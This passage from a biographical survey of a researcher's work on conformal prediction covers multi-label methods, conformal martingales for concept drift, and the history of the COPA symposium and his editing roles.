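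In other medical work, Papadopoulos studied abdominal pain with Gammerman and Vovk, and stroke risk with Kyriacou and Nicolaides. He and Gammerman also published on medical diagnosis with their doctoral student Antonis Lamprou, whose name appears as Lambrou on the papers.

### Malware, software and insurance

Conformal prediction can also indicate how far to trust a security alarm. Georgiou, Konstantinidis and Papadopoulos (2016), in *Malware Detection with Confidence Guarantees on Android Devices*, combined it with a neural network and tested the resulting detector on a real device. They report that its confidence measures are valid and that it needs little computation. Charalambos Eliades joined them for a journal article, *Android Malware Detection with Unbiased Confidence Guarantees* (2018), which uses dynamic analysis, examining how an app behaves while it runs. Such guarantees are hard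 to provide for malware, because its writers change their programs to avoid detection and new samples may not resemble the calibration data.

Papadopoulos worked with Papatheocharous and Andreou on interval estimates of the effort a software project will need. "Insurance Claim Prediction Using Unbiased Confidence Guarantees" appeared later, in 2025, at a conference on applications of AI.

### Texts with many labels

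Six of Papadopoulos's papers from 2014 to 2025 deal with multi-label problems, where one item can have several labels at once, such as a news article about politics, energy and Cyprus. These problems are awkward for conformal prediction because the number of possible answers doubles with each added label, so 20 labels give more than a million combinations.

One solution, binary relevance, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Papadopoulos and Lamprou published a conformal version in 2016. However, a 95% guarantee for each label does not give a 95% guarantee for all of them together. If each of 20 answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. Raising the confidence for each label to 99.75% would guarantee 95% overall, but the method would then need at least 399 calibration examples to rule out any answer.

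The main paper on text appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2022 and deals with tasks that have many possible labels. The CV from Frederick University lists Maltoudoglou, Paisios, Lenc, Martínek and Král as co-authors. Paisios belongs to COIN, while Lenc, Martínek and Král form a group in Pilsen in the Czech Republic. Lenc and Král had already published work on face recognition with Papadopoulos and Eliades in 2019.

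Two later papers change the nonconformity measure. The first, from 2024, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how errors on different labels tend to occur together. Papadopoulos wrote the second, "Incorporating Structural Penalties in Multi-label Conformal Prediction", with his doctoral student Kostas Katsios. PMLR published it in the 2025 proceedings of the Fourteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications (COPA), the main symposium in the field.

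In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) describe multi-label calibration as largely underexplored. Most labels do not apply to a given text, so the many correct negatives can dominate the usual measures of calibration. Henning and colleagues propose a measure that gives positive and negative labels equal weight, and they find that calibrating large language models' confidence scores on these tasks remains unsolved. Conformal prediction avoids part of this problem because its guarantee applies to the set of answers and does not require the model's own scores to be calibrated.

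### Data that change over time

All the guarantees so far require data that are exchangeable or drawn independently from one distribution. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction* that data arriving over time often violate both conditions, because the distribution shifts or each observation depends on earlier ones. For example, a model trained on last year's customers may be wrong about this year's. If the change alters the relationship the model has learned, researchers call it concept drift.

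Papadopoulos and Eliades have worked on detecting changes in data with conformal martingales. Each martingale is a running bet against exchangeability that starts with a capital of 1. The computer calculates a p-value for each new case. If the data are exchangeable and the computer breaks ties at random, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy can expect to gain. If the data have changed, new cases tend to look strange, so small p-values pile up and a bet on them makes money.

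After each case, the computer multiplies the capital by f(p), where the betting function f is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1. Ville's inequality limits false alarms by ensuring that, with exchangeable data, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. A user can therefore raise the alarm at 100 and retrain the model on recent data.

In 2020 Papadopoulos published a betting function based on a histogram of earlier p-values. The taller the bar a new p-value falls into, the larger the multiplier applied to the capital. With just two bars, the simplest case, the multipliers are 1.5 for the lower half and 0.5 for the upper half if three quarters of the p-values so far were below 0.5. If the pattern continues, four typical cases multiply the capital by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.69, and a starting capital of 1 passes 100 after roughly 35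 cases.

Ville's inequality does not limit how long a real change can go undetected. That delay depends on how well the betting function matches the change, and a martingale that has lost most of its capital during a long quiet period takes longer to recover. Several of the later papers are therefore about betting functions. Papadopoulos and Eliades applied martingales to classifying data streams in 2021 and proposed another betting function in 2022. A 2023 paper combined several martingales in an ensemble, and a 2024 article in the journal *Machine Learning* combined the ensemble with new betting functions. Another 2024 paper is about detecting change points in genetic data.

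Their COPA 2025 paper, "A Conformal Martingales Approach for Recurrent Concept Drift", is about changes that recur, such as seasonal ones. When earlier conditions return, a system that kept the old model can reuse it instead of waiting for enough new data to train another.

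## Conferences, proceedings and journal editing

Papadopoulos helped run a conference in Cyprus in 2010. In 2012, he organized a smaller workshop with Gammerman and Vovk, which became the COPA symposium. COPA has met every year since, and Papadopoulos and Eliades presented their work on recurring changes there.

### AIAI 2010

Papadopoulos was organizing chair of the sixth Artificial Intelligence Applications and Innovations (AIAI) conference. The series belongs to the International Federation for Information Processing and covers almost every kind of applied AI, from medical informatics to planning. He posted the call for papers, *CFP* (Papadopoulos, 2010), to an internet newsgroup on 31 January 2010, with full papers due on 19 February. In mid-February he extended the deadline to 29 March, citing "numerous requests".

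The general chairs were Max Bramer of the University of Portsmouth and Andreas Andreou, who had worked with Papadopoulos on estimating the effort that software projects require. Lazaros Iliadis of the Democritus University of Thrace chaired the programme committee, and Gammerman was one of three keynote speakers.

According to the call for papers, the AIAI conference was to be held in Ayia Napa on 5–7 October. The proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence Applications and Innovations* (2010), give the place as Larnaca and the dates as 6–7 October, so the organizers seem to have moved it and shortened it by a day. Papadopoulos, Andreou and Bramer edited the volume, which has 51 papers. In one of them, published before AIAI had a workshop on conformal prediction, Devetyarov and Nouretdinov used the method to add confidence measures to random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

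### The first workshop

Papadopoulos posted the call for papers, *CFP* (Papadopoulos, 2012), for the "1st Workshop on Conformal Prediction and its Applications" to the same newsgroup on 10 April 2012. The workshop was to run alongside that year's AIAI conference in Halkidiki, Greece, on 27–30 September. The programme chairs were Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk, with Vapnik and Chervonenkis as honorary chairs. Authors had 19 days to send a paper of up to ten pages to Papadopoulos's address at Frederick University. He evidently did much of the administration, but it is unclear from the call who proposed the workshop.

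Joining AIAI meant the organizers did not need their own venue or publisher. Springer printed the accepted papers in the main conference's proceedings.

The programme committee had 18 members from ten countries. Seven worked in Britain, four of them at Royal Holloway. Savvas Pericleous came from Frederick University, and Antonis Lamprou, listed as Lambrou, was still a doctoral student. Two others worked at nuclear fusion laboratories in Spain and Italy. The call listed nine uses of the method, from detecting ovarian cancer to assessing road surfaces. Papadopoulos had worked on at least three of them: abdominal pain, stroke risk and software effort.

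### From workshop to symposium

The workshop was held with AIAI for two more years, in Paphos, Cyprus, in 2013 and on Rhodes in 2014. Papadopoulos was one of five editors of the 2014 workshop volume, which covered COPA and three other workshops.

In April 2015 COPA moved to Egham, the home of Royal Holloway, as part of a conference on statistical learning and data sciences. The announcement, *Special Session on Conformal Prediction and its Applications*, lists the same three chairs and reuses most of the 2012 text, including all nine practical uses. Gammerman, Vovk and Papadopoulos also edited the proceedings of the whole conference.

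By 2016, when COPA met in Madrid as the "5th International Symposium", it had its own volume. The title had by then added "probabilistic prediction" to conformal prediction, which widened the scope to include Venn prediction. Papadopoulos did not edit the 2016 volume, but it includes his paper with Lambrou on multi-label problems, *Binary Relevance Multi-label Conformal Predictor* (Lambrou and Papadopoulos, 2016).

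Since 2017 the proceedings have appeared in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), an online series that also publishes some of the field's largest conferences. Papadopoulos edited the 2017 volume with Gammerman, Vovk and Zhiyuan Luo. Its contents, as listed by the bibliography site researchr, include several papers on drug discovery and one by Eliades and Papadopoulos on face recognition. COPA has grown considerably since then:

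| Year | Place | Contributions | Papadopoulos's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stockholm | 17 papers | Co-editor |
| 2023 | Limassol | 33 full papers, 7 extended abstracts | General chair and co-editor |
| 2025 | Egham | 36 full papers, 13 extended abstracts | Co-editor |
| 2026 | Mölndal, Sweden | 64 papers of all lengths | Not an editor |

### Limassol and after

The symposium returned to Cyprus on 13–15 September 2023, organized by Frederick University. The call for papers, *COPA 2023* on EasyChair, lists Papadopoulos as the only general chair and Vapnik, Gammerman and Vovk as honorary chairs. Papadopoulos edited the proceedings with Khuong An Nguyen, Henrik Boström and Lars Carlsson.

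The largest group of papers was on applications. One predicted how many calories professional cyclists would need, and another was about recognizing railway signals. Anastasios Angelopoulos, co-author of a widely read 2021 introduction to conformal prediction, gave a tutorial on data whose distribution shifts. The sponsors included the investment adviser Albourne and the Cypriot telephone company Cyta.

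The preface by Papadopoulos and colleagues lists all the authors and committee members, and many names appear in both lists. Half of the 40 contributions had at least one author who edited the volume or sat on the programme committee, as did 26 of 49 in 2025. Such overlap is common at specialist meetings, where the people best able to review a paper are often those who write on the subject. It also shows how much COPA depended on a core of regular participants. Seven of the 18 committee members from 2012 served again in 2023, and four of those seven also served in 2025.

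The 2025 symposium took place at Royal Holloway, which Papadopoulos and colleagues call "the birthplace of Conformal Prediction" in that year's preface. It marked twenty years since Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, their book on the method. Papadopoulos was one of six editors, and his students Eliades and Katsios were on the programme committee.

A different group edited the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026). Boström and Carlsson had edited earlier volumes, and the other four editors, Ernst Ahlberg, Ulf Johansson, Alberto Carlevaro and Johan Hallberg Szabadváry, had each served on the committee in 2023 or 2025. None of the four inventors of the inductive method for regression was an editor.

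It is unclear whether Papadopoulos had a paper or a committee role in 2026. The volume includes a paper led by Eliades on detecting changes in data with several variables, and one led by Katsios on MuLaConf, a Python package for multi-label problems. According to MuLaConf's *Getting Started*, the package implements the method that Katsios and Papadopoulos published in 2025, so the volume includes work based on his research even if he was not an author.

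### The 2019 award and invited talks

Papadopoulos's Frederick University CV lists the best paper award at COPA 2019, held that September in Golden Sands, Bulgaria, but does not give the paper's title. He co-wrote two papers at the conference, either of which could have won. He and Eliades wrote "Applying Conformal Prediction to control an exoskeleton", about a powered frame that the wearer controls with brain signals. Conformal prediction allowed the system to hold back a command when the meaning of the signals was uncertain. He wrote "A Deep Neural Network Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Text Classification" with Paisios and the group in Pilsen. It reported preliminary results on a standard collection of Reuters news stories.

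The CV also lists seven invited talks between 2016 and 2022, counting one lecture series as a single entry. Five introduced conformal prediction to new audiences:

- the China University of Petroleum in Beijing (a lecture series in 2016 and a talk in 2018)
- Bangkok University (2017)
- the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen (2019)
- Halmstad University in Sweden (2022)

The Beijing series covered the basics, classification, regression and Venn prediction. He gave the Pilsen talk five months before the joint paper with researchers there. The other two talks were about applied AI. In 2021 he spoke to a European network on how smaller companies could use AI, and at Halmstad he also presented EnterCY, the tourism project.

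### Books and journals

Papadopoulos co-edited *Measures of Complexity* (2015), a volume of essays honouring Alexey Chervonenkis. Chervonenkis and Vapnik are best known for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can separate into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension helps explain when a rule that fits the training data will also work on new cases. By 2019 COPA's prizes for the best paper and best student paper were named after Chervonenkis.

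From 2015 to 2018 Papadopoulos was an associate editor of *Evolving Systems*, a Springer journal. He has also been a guest editor, the person who selects and oversees the papers for a single issue on one theme. The count of these issues varies. In the biography at the end of his 2024 article, Papadopoulos gives the number as seven, whereas the CV lists four:

- *International Journal on Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2012 and 2015
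- *Intelligent Decision Technologies*, 2013
- *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, 2015

A fifth, in *Pattern Recognition*, is missing from the CV. Papadopoulos edited it with Nguyen and Vineeth Balasubramanian, a member of the first COPA committee. It seems to date from between the September 2024 and September 2025 symposia. Two of the seven remain unidentified if he counted this one while it was still in preparation, and three if he did not. The CV is short, so it may leave some out.

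Several of these special issues grew out of conferences. The organizers of AIAI 2010 promised to place selected papers in the *International Journal on Artificial Intelligence Tools*, so the 2012 issue probably came from that conference. Special issues let researchers from a little-known workshop publish in established journals. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman edited the 2015 issue of *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on conformal prediction. It includes Vovk's paper on cross-conformal prediction, a compromise between the full and inductive methods.

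### Beyond COPA

After the Stockholm meeting, Gammerman, Vovk and colleagues (2018) still called conformal prediction "an emerging technique" in their journal editorial, *Conformal and probabilistic prediction with applications*. Carlsson, Cherubin and Nguyen (2026), introducing another special issue of *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it was becoming the standard tool for guarantees on machine learning. They added that its researchers now work on every continent and publish regularly in the top machine learning conferences. All three specialize in the method, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but plenty of evidence shows that the field has grown beyond its symposium.

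COPA is still largely European. It has met only in Europe or online, and 22 of the 29 members of its 2025 programme committee worked in Europe. But it also attracts prominent researchers from elsewhere. Matteo Sesia, a statistician at the University of Southern California, reports in *COPA 2025* (Sesia, 2025) that he and Vladimir Svetnik won that year's best paper award for a paper on identifying high-risk patients when some patients leave a study early.

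Other venues have also covered the subject. The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted workshops on closely related methods in 2021 and 2022. *Efficient Confidence Set Enumeration for Multi-label Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Capelli and Lagniez, 2026) addresses the rapid growth in the number of label combinations, a problem Papadopoulos has worked on since 2014. It was published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a much older and broader meeting than COPA.

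In 2026, the Royal Society devoted a theme issue of one of its journals to conformal prediction. Papadopoulos contributed a review of multi-label methods that compares their guarantees and how well they handle many labels. Another review in the issue covers 106 papers on large language models alone, more than twice the number of contributions to COPA 2025 on all subjects. The introduction by Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, also describes uses outside universities. The drug company AstraZeneca uses conformal and Venn prediction to reduce the number of compounds it must test in the laboratory. The Washington Post has used conformal prediction to forecast the range of likely election results, and Microsoft uses it to detect anomalies in its Azure cloud service.

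Nguyen and colleagues cite 29 works in their preface, only one of which is a COPA paper. Most of the others come from statistics journals and large machine learning conferences. The preface explains the inductive method without citing either of Papadopoulos's 2002 papers, although Gammerman and Vovk co-wrote both those papers and the preface.
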